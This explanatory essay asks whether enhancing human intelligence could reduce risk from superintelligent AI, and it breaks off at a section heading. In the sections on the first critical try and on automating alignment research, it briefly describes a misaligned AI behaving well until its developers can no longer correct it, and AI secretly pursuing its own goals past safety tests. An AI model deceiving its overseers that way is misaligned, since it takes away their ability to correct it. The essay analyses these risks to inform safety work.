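# Could Enhancing Human Intelligence Reduce the Risk from Superintelligent AI?

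## The proposal and the three things it might achieve

Human intelligence enhancement, which some writers call "amplification" or "augmentation", is any method that raises people's ability to solve problems. Doctors, teachers and economists have their own reasons to want it, but since the late 2000s a small group of writers has argued that it might also protect humanity from artificial intelligence. They reason that if people are about to build machines far smarter than themselves, and nobody knows how to make such machines safe, smarter people might find out how or have the sense to wait. The best-known supporter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

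### Why superintelligence worries people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace this idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called superintelligence "the last invention biological man would ever need to make", since it would be better at inventing than its makers. Bostrom left open whether the result would be good or bad, and thought it might depend on the goals that designers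 gave the first such system.

The problem of alignment is to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want, even when the AI is more capable than they are. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe two ways a failure could become a catastrophe. People might hand over one decision after another to machines until they could no longer replace them. Or AGIs might multiply or improve too suddenly for anyone to react. Neither route requires malice. Extra resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal, so a capable system that was indifferent to people could take what they need to live. Programming human values into the system would also be difficult, because philosophers have never managed to state those values precisely. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, a machine whose only goal was to satisfy human preferences might alter people's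 brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

People disagree about how likely any of this is. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks extinction could be more likely than not and wants an international ban on more powerful AI systems. Plenty of other researchers think the danger is small or the whole scenario far-fetched. The case for enhancement as a safeguard comes mostly from the pessimists. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and publishes under the name tsvibt, has written much of it, including *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first, and that solving alignment is extremely hard. (HIA is human intelligence amplification. X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most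 of humanity's potential.) Someone who finds either premise too strong should discount the benefits of enhancement accordingly, though not necessarily to zero.

### What counts as intelligence

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the bottleneck is thinking, rather than strength, stamina or money. This covers mathematics and engineering, but also judgement, wisdom, creativity, empathy and political charisma. It excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness. In practice the definition narrows to IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure and researchers can hardly raise a trait they cannot measure. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this is a cause for concern, since raising only the measurable traits could distort something. The concern matters because much of what supporters hope for is better judgement about AI, while most of the methods aim to raise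 test scores.

IQ tests place people on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. About one person in six scores above 115, one in 44 above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. These scores rank people against one another and do not measure thinking in absolute units. They also do not extend to machines. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that nobody has a general measure of intelligence that is meaningful across all possible minds.

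Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, enough to turn average ability into exceptional ability. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation (SD) and strong if it adds more than 2.5, and admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary. The difference matters because of its effect on the number of people with very high IQs. Suppose a weak method adds half an SD and one person in ten uses it. Users who would have scored 152.5 reach 160. Scores above 152.5 are about seven times as common as scores above 160, so the population ends up with about 1.6 times as many people above 160. If a strong method adds three SDs but only one person in a hundred uses it, users who would have scored 115 reach 160. Scores above 160 become some 5,000 times as common among users and about fifty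 times as common in the whole population. This calculation assumes that users are a random sample and that the method works equally well on everyone, including people already near the top, which no existing method has been shown to do.

Benson-Tilsen's real target is higher still. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would be that intelligent. Far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived, so no test could confirm that anyone had reached that level. An IQ figure that high is only a loose way of describing extreme ability.

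### Three different aims

Arguments about the proposal often go wrong because people have different aims in mind. The aims differ in who would have to become smarter, by how much and by when.

The most ambitious aim is for humans to keep pace with AI, so that no machine ever becomes far more intelligent than people. Sotala and Yampolskiy count "merging with machines" among the more promising medium-term responses to AGI. Keeping pace is difficult because AI keeps improving. A person with 50 extra IQ points still has only one brain, while the owner of an AI can buy more chips and run more copies. Keeping pace therefore seems to require a mind that is partly or wholly electronic and that continues to improve for as long as AI does.

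Yudkowsky's hope is narrower. As tsvibt (2025) understands it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the world first delays AGI, and very smart people then use the time to solve alignment. They must be good enough to design a safe superintelligence on the first attempt that matters, but they need not match it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It), an appeal for research, suggests that "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough. A fairly small number of such people could do the work. But the plan depends on a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more powerful general AI, usually by international agreement. If the enhanced researchers start life as embryos, the halt has to last until they have grown up and learned the field. Unenhanced people would have to negotiate the halt and keep it in force.

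Enhancement might also improve how society decides whether to build AI, how fast and under what rules. If Anyone Builds It offers this partly as a fallback, on the grounds that treaties, laws and professional rules are hard problems too and smarter people would have a better chance of getting them right. Tsvibt suggests several ways it could happen. Heads of AI laboratories who were better at working out consequences might see that they were building something lethal, and stop. If many obviously brilliant people all thought AGI too dangerous to build, other researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings. And if human scientists were already curing cancer quickly, the public would have less reason to risk building a machine to do it. Some of this is speculative, as tsvibt says of the thoughts on how clever children end up in AI research. Because this aim works through large numbers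 of people, even weak enhancement might help. Of the three aims, it also depends most on judgement, which IQ tests are not designed to measure.

A single method could serve one aim and fail another. A few hundred prodigies who reached maturity in 2060 might be exactly what the alignment plan calls for, provided a halt had held, but they would come too late to help with the decisions that governments face in the 2030s. Supporters also can't count on steering the benefit, because some of the people a method makes smarter will build AI. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any method will be open to everyone, since restricting it to people of good character looks infeasible and would be ethically fraught anyway.

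### The methods

Every method runs into an awkward question. If a modest change to the brain would make people smarter, why did evolution not make it already? Benson-Tilsen discusses this under the name "Algernon's law": a change that evolution could have made but did not was probably useless or harmful to survival and reproduction. There are ways round it. Modern people can feed a hungrier brain than their ancestors could, they have electronics, and they can select for a trait much harder than nature did. The main candidates are these:

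- In embryo selection, parents choose which IVF embryo to implant partly by its polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Germline editing changes DNA in embryos or reproductive cells, so that the change is present throughout the child's body and passes to later generations.
- Adult gene editing would put helpful variants into the brain cells of people who are already grown.
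- Drugs and training, from caffeine to memory exercises, try to get more out of the brain a person has.
- A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and some designs would connect distant regions of one brain or join two brains together.
- Brain emulation would scan a human brain and run it as software, which engineers could then speed up or alter.
- AI as a thinking tool leaves the brain alone and gives part of the work to a machine.

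The methods are at very different stages. Companies already screen embryos by polygenic score, mainly to lower the risk of disease, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation is also an odd safeguard because, as Benson-Tilsen warns, partial success could give AI developers a major advance. Benson-Tilsen favours germline engineering, and the *Overview* dismisses most drugs, training and sleep advice as "weaksauce". It ranks the methods in a table of figures that Benson-Tilsen openly describes as made up, which is a fair indication of how little anyone has measured.

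### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky was skeptical at first. In a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) questioned the assumption that making humans smarter would be easier or safer than building a safe AI. The passage, which a blog reposted as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), considers the extreme case of scanning a person into a computer neuron by neuron. Because the brain is so messy, simulating it faithfully would take far more computing power than the brain itself has, and people with that much computing power could presumably try to build AI directly. But Yudkowsky added that he "may switch jobs" if some enhancement technique turned out to be easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

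In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky helped to found, debated whether cognitive enhancement would lower existential risk. Supporters cited research in which more intelligent people avoided some reasoning biases, though far from all, and a correlation between cognitive ability and quality of government. Critics answered that the correlation might only reflect differences between rich and poor countries, or that good government might improve schools and so raise test scores. Another objection from that debate is still raised today, that fairly intelligent, well-meaning people create the most dangerous technologies, so having more of them might add to the danger.

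In the journal article *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, Verdoux (2010) argued that enhancement could improve people's ability to analyse and control existential risks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public and discussed enhancement both as a way to prepare for machine superintelligence and as a possible path to superintelligence with risks of its own.

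Yudkowsky grew steadily more pessimistic that the people available could solve alignment, and came to sum up his advice as "back off and augment". When another researcher asked how augmented humans would go about the problem, he replied that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment harder. An appeal on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, now takes this advice to biotech researchers, investors and policymakers and invites them to get in touch. The organisers say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology. They offer a reading list and introductions, so for now the proposal is a call for research and not yet a programme.

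### Two ways to judge a forecast

There are two ways to predict whether any of this would work. Suppose four teachers plan to write a textbook. They count twelve chapters, allow a month for each and expect to finish in a year. They are taking an inside view, a judgement based on the details and mechanisms of the case at hand. A colleague instead asks how long other groups of teachers took to write their textbooks, and learns that most needed three years and several gave up. The colleague is taking an outside view, a judgement based on how similar past cases turned out. The past cases the colleague treats as similar are the reference class. A different reference class, such as textbooks by experienced textbook writers, might give a more optimistic estimate.

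*Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people also use these terms for the contrast between trusting one's own reasoning and giving weight to other people's opinions, and that some would like to retire both terms. The forecasting sense is the one that matters in the argument over enhancement. Benson-Tilsen relies almost entirely on the inside view, reasoning from what genes do, how brains work and what clever people might choose to work on. Someone taking the outside view would look at how earlier schemes to make people smarter turned out, or how often a slow technology has arrived in time to head off a fast one. The two sides disagree about which of those cases count.

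## Could smarter people solve what today's researchers cannot?

Yudkowsky hopes that a halt will buy time for very able people to solve alignment. The reasoning behind that hope involves no data about genes or brains. Supporters give it most fully in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. What holds alignment back is a shortage of ideas, more than a shortage of money, computers or staff.
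2. A solution has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill or overpower everyone if its goals were wrong.
3. Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
4. People somewhat more able than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to.

If all four are true, creating such people would give humanity a chance it otherwise lacks. The argument also assumes that enhanced people would want roughly what everyone else wants, which supporters see as the great advantage of humans over machines.

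### Is alignment short of ideas?

Benson-Tilsen lists things that nobody knows how to do: build an aligned AGI, stop AI progress for good, or persuade nearly everyone for a hundred years not to build one. Each requires ideas we don't have, and ideas come from brainpower. Ideas matter more for doing good than for doing harm, because few of the possible outcomes are good. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next.

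Hardly anyone disputes that the ideas are missing, but it is less clear that smarter people would supply them. A field can also lack ideas because few people have worked on it, they have worked on the wrong questions, or they have nothing to experiment on. An example in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* fits more than one of these explanations. For decades, most neural networks used a fiddly function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input. Sigmoids pass learning signals badly through many layers. The function that replaced them, the ReLU, outputs the input if it is positive and zero if it is not, and it works much better. Yudkowsky argues that a textbook from the future would be full of simple, sturdy tricks like this, and that the people building the first dangerous AI won't have it. Many bright researchers missed the ReLU even though a teenager can understand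 it. Perhaps smarter researchers would have found it sooner, or perhaps the field only needed more people trying things.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, doubted that higher IQs were what researchers lacked. He thought it unlikely that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build a safe AI while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe one by trial and error. He guessed that people in the 130 to 170 range could work out safe AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against people building the unsafe kind. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140. He knew too many high-IQ people who would consider it a success if an AI maximised Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description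 of something. Such an AI might fill the universe with static, because random noise scores very high on that measure.

Muehlhauser offered no calculation for the 50 to 150 years, and said that Yudkowsky and other colleagues disagreed with parts of his analysis. In a 2023 post, which one bibliography lists as *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*, Yudkowsky wrote that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without intelligence augmentation first. He had earlier said in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties was impossible for ordinary human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. The two statements are compatible because he thinks people will not get those retries. His stated reason in 2023, which concerns institutions at least as much as intelligence, was that present-day civilisation and its academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment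 work from bogus work.

Some people say that wisdom and values are what is missing. Benson-Tilsen replies that wisdom and judgement are also hard cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. That is fair, but it does not settle Muehlhauser's doubt. He questioned whether IQ is still the limiting factor in how well people do philosophy once it is already very high, and did not deny that philosophy takes thinking.

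### The first critical try

Engineers normally learn from failure, as when a bridge falls down and they build the next one better. AI developers can do the same while their systems are too weak to do lasting harm. The critical attempt comes when a misaligned system would be strong enough to stop its developers from correcting it. A method that worked on every weaker system might then fail, because a more capable AI has options the weaker ones lacked, including behaving well until its developers can no longer correct it.

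Benson-Tilsen argues that people who just want to build AGI can try many times, because a failed attempt leaves everyone alive and teaches them something. People who want to build a safe AGI get only one try, so they depend far more on theory and foresight. Greater intelligence should therefore help them more, although it would also speed up capabilities research, which depends on ideas too.

The danger of the first critical try depends partly on the size of the step. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a hopeful scenario in which each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last and helps to check the next. But they warn that one overly optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone caught the mistake. Small steps make the critical try less uncertain, but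 it still has to be made.

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, either. The philosopher Carlsmith treats its difficulty as set by nature, and warns against planning only for the worst case. People who insist on provably safe AI, for example, may neglect ordinary precautions that would be enough if alignment is only moderately hard. But Carlsmith is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to a plan to die if it is very hard. Enhancement is a plan for that very hard case. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, ordinary researchers will manage it and smarter ones will add little.

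### Alchemists and Einstein

For centuries alchemists thought they were close to turning lead into gold. This can be done, but it takes nuclear physics. *Why would making humans smarter help?* points out that knowing how to do something is a very different state of mind from merely having had a thrilling insight about it, and that in principle the two should feel different. The alchemists could not tell them apart. Modern scientists do better, but they still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go. This usually does no great harm, because one person's mistaken theory does not kill everybody.

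Bowkis and colleagues give the more respectable example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in it despite having little evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such errors because physicists can test their ideas. Psychologists find it harder to test theirs, so their field corrects itself less well.

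Alignment is in a worse position than either, because nobody can safely give a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as the AI's score on honesty tests or the signals inside its network, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that lacks clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

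Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose each of five safety tests would miss a misaligned AI one time in five. All five will miss it about one time in 3,000 if they fail independently, but one time in five if they share a single blind spot. A researcher who wrongly assumes the tests are independent will be far too confident, even though every individual result was correct. Premise 3 therefore has support from people who are not arguing for human enhancement.

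The alchemists are weak evidence that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Isaac Newton was brilliant and practised alchemy for years, but he lacked a theory of atoms and the instruments to test one. An average chemistry student today understands better than Newton did why chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold. Chemists got better mainly by improving their methods, which suggests working on better methods for checking alignment research. Supporters of enhancement can answer that chemists needed centuries of failed experiments to develop those methods, and that alignment researchers cannot risk such failures.

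Premise 4 is the boldest. Its main example is general relativity, which Einstein worked out from a few hints in the evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. According to the supplement, people one or two steps above Einstein in intelligence might notice and correct their own rationalisations, and might even stop expecting clever ideas to work when they will not.

People who could judge more accurately whether a design is safe would be valuable even if their ideas were no better than anyone else's. Suppose two teams each have a design for a superintelligence that has a one in five chance of being safe. The first team is 95% sure of its design and switches it on. The second team knows the chance is one in five, so it keeps working, which protects everyone from a design that is probably unsafe even though the team has not solved the problem.

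The supplement describes two different standards for enhanced people. It says that "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed", but also that they would still make plenty of mistakes, only without being systematically overconfident. Someone who meets the second standard and is 90% sure will be wrong one time in ten, which is a terrible risk to take with everyone's life. People building a superintelligence would have to be almost certain of success, with good reason. Einstein did not always meet even the lower standard. On the very problem that supporters cite, he defended an earlier version of general relativity with the wrong equations from 1913 until late 1915. Premise 4 is a guess, because nobody has met a person one or two steps beyond Einstein.

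Even if such people existed and found a solution, everyone else would still have to recognise it. Suppose fifty enhanced researchers announced that a design was safe, but many ordinary experts could not follow the proof. A government would have to decide whom to trust. The enhanced researchers might have an excellent record in physics or medicine, but nobody would have a record of aligning superintelligences. Yudkowsky says that institutions can't tell good alignment work from bad. If he is right, adding brilliant researchers would not by itself solve that problem.

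### The reversal test

Another argument does not depend on the details of alignment. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Experiments suggest that this bias is common. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, about 60% preferred to keep it, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58% preferred to keep their own service, and only 6% chose the first group's.

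The test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, needs to explain why the present level can't be improved on. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, they are claiming that humanity is exactly at a peak, and most points on a curve are not peaks. If they have no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

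Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has probably tuned the size of the heart to the size of the body, but they doubt that it has tuned intelligence to modern life, which demands reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material.

They also offer a "double reversal test", in which a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. A safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would accept it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than they were at the beginning. Should they poison the water to prevent this? If that seems absurd, then raising intelligence would apparently have been good even without the poison.

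Benson-Tilsen applies the simple test to existential risk, while admitting that the result is not really a proof. The argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

The first line of argument is weaker than it looks, because lower intelligence could reduce existential risk from AI even if, as most people would agree, it would be bad for humanity in general. A less intelligent species might take centuries longer to invent AGI, or never manage it. Muehlhauser leaned, unhappily, towards the view that a world with slower economic growth would have a better chance of building safe AI. Someone who shares that view can consistently answer the reversal question by saying that slightly lower intelligence might be safer. Bostrom and Ord accept answers of this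 kind. They say the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass their test on a related question, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

Another reply is that people have adapted society to human intelligence, even though evolution may not have adapted human intelligence to modern society. Laws, exams and security measures are designed for people of roughly current intelligence. Controls on dangerous materials, for example, rely partly on most people being unable to make a weapon from them. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar point about height. Making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since clothes, buildings and vehicles are made for people of current heights. With intelligence, they think the difficulties of adjusting would be temporary and the benefits permanent.

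That answer works for school timetables and tax codes but not for extinction, which would make the harm permanent too. If a sudden supply of clever people led to AGI before governments had learned to control it, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. Benson-Tilsen takes a version of this worry seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which raises the possibility that many things speeding up at once could strain a social system until it collapses.

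Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. If a small decrease in intelligence would make things worse, a small increase should make them better, unless humanity is already at the best level. But the best level could easily lie between the present average and a point 50 IQ points higher. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way they overlooked. The test is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that slightly smarter people would be dangerous, but it is little help in judging the effect of a few hundred people far outside the normal range.

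### Are enhanced humans already aligned?

*Why would making humans smarter help?* describes humans as "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would have much the same brain structure and emotions. Carlsmith similarly argues that enhanced human labour in general inherits human motives by default. People who raise a very clever child start with something much more familiar than AI developers do, who have to put acceptable goals into a system whose workings they barely understand.

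Some methods would put this at risk. A genetic method that used variants already common in the population would probably leave people recognisably human. There is less reason to expect this of a brain emulation that engineers had edited, and Carlsmith stresses that emulation keeps its advantage only if it preserves motives as well as abilities. Values might also shift less directly. Enhancement could strengthen some kinds of thinking more than others, as *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes, and people who know they are enhanced may come to see themselves differently. The supplement's reassurance covers modest enhancement, so it does not obviously apply to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations.

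Ordinary human motives also fall short of what the word "aligned" suggests, because they include ambition, greed and loyalty to one's own side. The people now building advanced AI have normal human minds, and Yudkowsky thinks their work will kill everyone. The plan requires people who are careful and public-spirited when the stakes are enormous, and many unenhanced humans are neither.

Being human doesn't stop anyone from seizing power either. The supplement acknowledges that this is a reasonable fear about "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". It says the problem should be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. These conditions are sensible, but the first two are hard to meet with embryos, because nobody can check an embryo for altruism and its genes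 are in place from the start.

Benson-Tilsen would rather make enhancement available to everyone. If only a few people have it, they may use it to escape the control of the rest, but if it is widespread, the decent majority also becomes better at restraining the others. This protects against a power grab better than choosing nice people does, but it gives up the chance to choose who benefits. The two safeguards could be combined by offering enhancement to everyone and then selecting a team from the enhanced people once they grow up, though that would take a generation.

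On balance, enhanced people would be safer than a superintelligent machine. They would probably be less alien, and they would be easier to outvote because they could not copy themselves thousands of times. But these advantages do not make it safe to trust a small group of them with the future.

### Handing the work to AI instead

The main alternative to enhancing people is to have AI do the alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results would then help people automate the harder "conceptual" work safely. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, AI agents and human researchers together estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the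 risk looks low enough, the new generation is deployed and helps assess its successor.

Critics of enhancement say that Yudkowsky's plan is the same as having AI do the research, except that it relies on smarter humans. Both plans leave the problem to some future, smarter mind and trust it to care about the right things. The critics add that anyone who assumes humans stay trustworthy as they become more intelligent has assumed away much of what makes AI frightening. AI also has advantages as a research assistant. Developers can copy it, test it thousands of times, watch everything it does and switch it off, and it would be wrong to treat a person that way.

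Defenders reply that they favor the substitution because human motives are familiar and an AI's are not. *Why would making humans smarter help?* adds two objections to relying on an AI. An AI that could solve a deep problem that the best human researchers cannot solve would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also could not train it specifically for alignment or check its proposals, because they have no known right answers to compare them with.

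Bowkis and colleagues support the second objection by arguing that even an AI that isn't plotting against its makers could cause disaster through honest mistakes. Training rewards AI for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones that judges miss. AI also makes strange mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Copies of one AI share the same training, so they may share the same blind spots. They can also produce more research than anyone can read, and may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

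Enhanced people would do better on most of these points. They would make recognisably human mistakes, differ from one another and write at human speed. But they too would want their colleagues' approval, and ordinary people might find their arguments just as hard to follow as an AI's. Bowkis and colleagues, who do not propose enhancement, want researchers to train AI to do hard-to-check work reliably, either by training it on easier tasks and predicting how the skill carries over, or by breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check. They think both approaches have serious unsolved problems.

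AI's mathematical results in 2026 have changed this argument. OpenAI reported in October that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI followed in November. Smarter humans are therefore no longer the only possible source of the missing idea for problems of this kind. The results also weaken the supplement's first objection, because the AI systems that solved these deep problems, which had defeated the best human mathematicians, have not overpowered anyone. How hard a problem is for humans is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI that can solve it would be, though it is still unknown whether an AI that could solve alignment would be as manageable as these systems.

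The second objection still holds, because mathematicians can check a proof, but no comparable check exists for the claim that a superintelligence will treat people well. OpenAI's proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, a day after the models found it. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in July that an AI-found counterexample to another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was extremely quick to verify. AI could also prove theorems about an alignment scheme, but someone would still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions describe the real machine and whether its conclusion is what people want.

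In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are initial results, and the group plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

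Some alignment research is checkable too, and AI is already doing well at it. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures. For deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers without making the model less capable. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate test with long conversations. This is real progress on the kind of work Carlsmith would automate first. But such work needs a score to improve, and people fear that a superintelligent system could score perfectly and still be dangerous. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith grants that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, in which case safety would fall behind as AI took over both.

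AI has therefore weakened premise 1 more than premise 3. If machines can produce ideas in bulk, the scarce ability is judging which ideas to trust, and the best remaining argument for enhancing people is that they might judge better. But the evidence is also thinnest for this ability, because Muehlhauser's doubt about high IQ concerned this kind of judgement. The two plans are compatible. Carlsmith suggests using a narrow scientific AI to speed up brain emulation or some other form of enhancement. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hope that AI built for biotechnology could help, provided that the race to superintelligence has stopped first.

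## Would enhancement speed safety work more than AI development?

Enhancement reduces the risk only if it helps alignment and regulation more than it helps AI development. Enhanced people would not have to work on alignment. Some would, but many would go into medicine or finance, and others would join AI companies or discover an idea needed to build AGI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects enhancement to speed up both "various forms of machine intelligence" and work on the control problem, his term for alignment, along with much else in science and the economy. Betz (2017) mapped the book's arguments in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. In that map, the principle of differential technological development, which is that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, supports opposite policies. Enhancement is protective if it helps people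 solve the control problem, but dangerous if it becomes another route to superintelligence.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) also describe ways that enhancement could either lower or raise the risk. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how failures combine to cause an accident, with six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Enhancement could block one of these conditions by helping people keep up with an AI, so that it never gains a decisive advantage. But enhanced people might also build the unsafe AI, which is another of the six conditions. Barrett and Baum did not quantify either effect because they thought the uncertainty was too great.

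### Foresight against trial and error

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, restates Bostrom's reason to expect enhancement to help alignment more than AI development. People might create superintelligence by trial and error, whereas alignment may take foresight, planning and mathematical ability. Since alignment researchers may get only one critical try, extra intelligence should help them more. McAleese adds that more intelligent people may be quicker to see why alignment matters, though that depends on how strongly intelligence correlates with good judgement.

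Safe versions of a technology often take longer to develop than dangerous ones. McAleese gives the example of nuclear fusion. Physicists had a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but engineers are still trying to generate electricity from controlled fusion. This supports only part of Bostrom's argument. Fusion research has had many brilliant people and has also needed decades of expensive experiments, so the safe version of a technology can be harder to build even if greater intelligence alone would not speed it up.

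McAleese also suggests ways to get similar benefits without enhancing anyone. Researchers could turn vague safety worries into concrete challenges and benchmarks, which would let them make progress by trial and error. They could break hard problems into pieces that moderately talented people can solve. Recruiting more people would also help, because the best person in a large group is usually better than the best in a small one. If all this worked, alignment would become more like the rest of AI research, so enhancement would be less necessary and would lose much of the advantage that Bostrom sees in it.

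Muehlhauser passed on a related suggestion from the researcher Carl Shulman that enhancement might make AI development depend more on its designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. That would presumably help safety, since people can more easily control a system they understand. Muehlhauser agreed but doubted the effect would be large enough to change the outcome.

### When the slower field overtakes

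How much enhancement would speed up each field depends on how much of the field's time is limited by thinking. Suppose thinking is the bottleneck for a share *f* of the time a field needs, and the rest goes on things that faster thinking wouldn't speed up, such as building data centres or waiting for experiments. If enhancement makes people think *k* times faster, the time needed falls to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of what it was. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

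In an invented example, AI development takes 20 years without enhancement and alignment takes 30, so alignment is finished ten years too late.

| Years needed | No enhancement | Thinking 2 times faster | Thinking 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, *f* = 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| AI development, *f* = 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| AI development, *f* = 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 9.3 |

If AI development depends mostly on hardware and experiments (*f* = 0.3), making people think twice as fast would bring AI three years sooner, and alignment would still finish a year too late. If people thought three times as fast, alignment would finish two years before AI. Alignment finishes first only when the speedup, *k*, is above 2.25, so a modest enhancement would not be enough.

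If AI development depends on thinking as much as alignment does (*f* = 0.8), AGI arrives before alignment is solved, whatever the speedup. The gap narrows from ten years to less than five, but AGI arrives in under ten years. With these starting times, no amount of enhancement gets alignment solved first once *f* for AI development reaches 0.7. *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that if AGI is already on track to come first, speeding up both fields equally only makes it come sooner.

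The example favors enhancement by assuming that everyone in both fields benefits from the first day. If people start thinking three times faster only after ten years, and the remaining work has the same mix, AI development takes 18 years and alignment a little over 19, so AI development still finishes first.

Treating enhancement as a speedup may also understate its value, because greater intelligence might let people solve problems they would otherwise never solve. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that present-day people will not solve alignment would replace the 30 years with "never". On that view the race is already lost, so enhancement could shorten the time humanity has left but could hardly make the final outcome worse. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers have a fair chance of solving alignment has much more to lose by speeding up AI developers.

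### Where the extra brainpower would go

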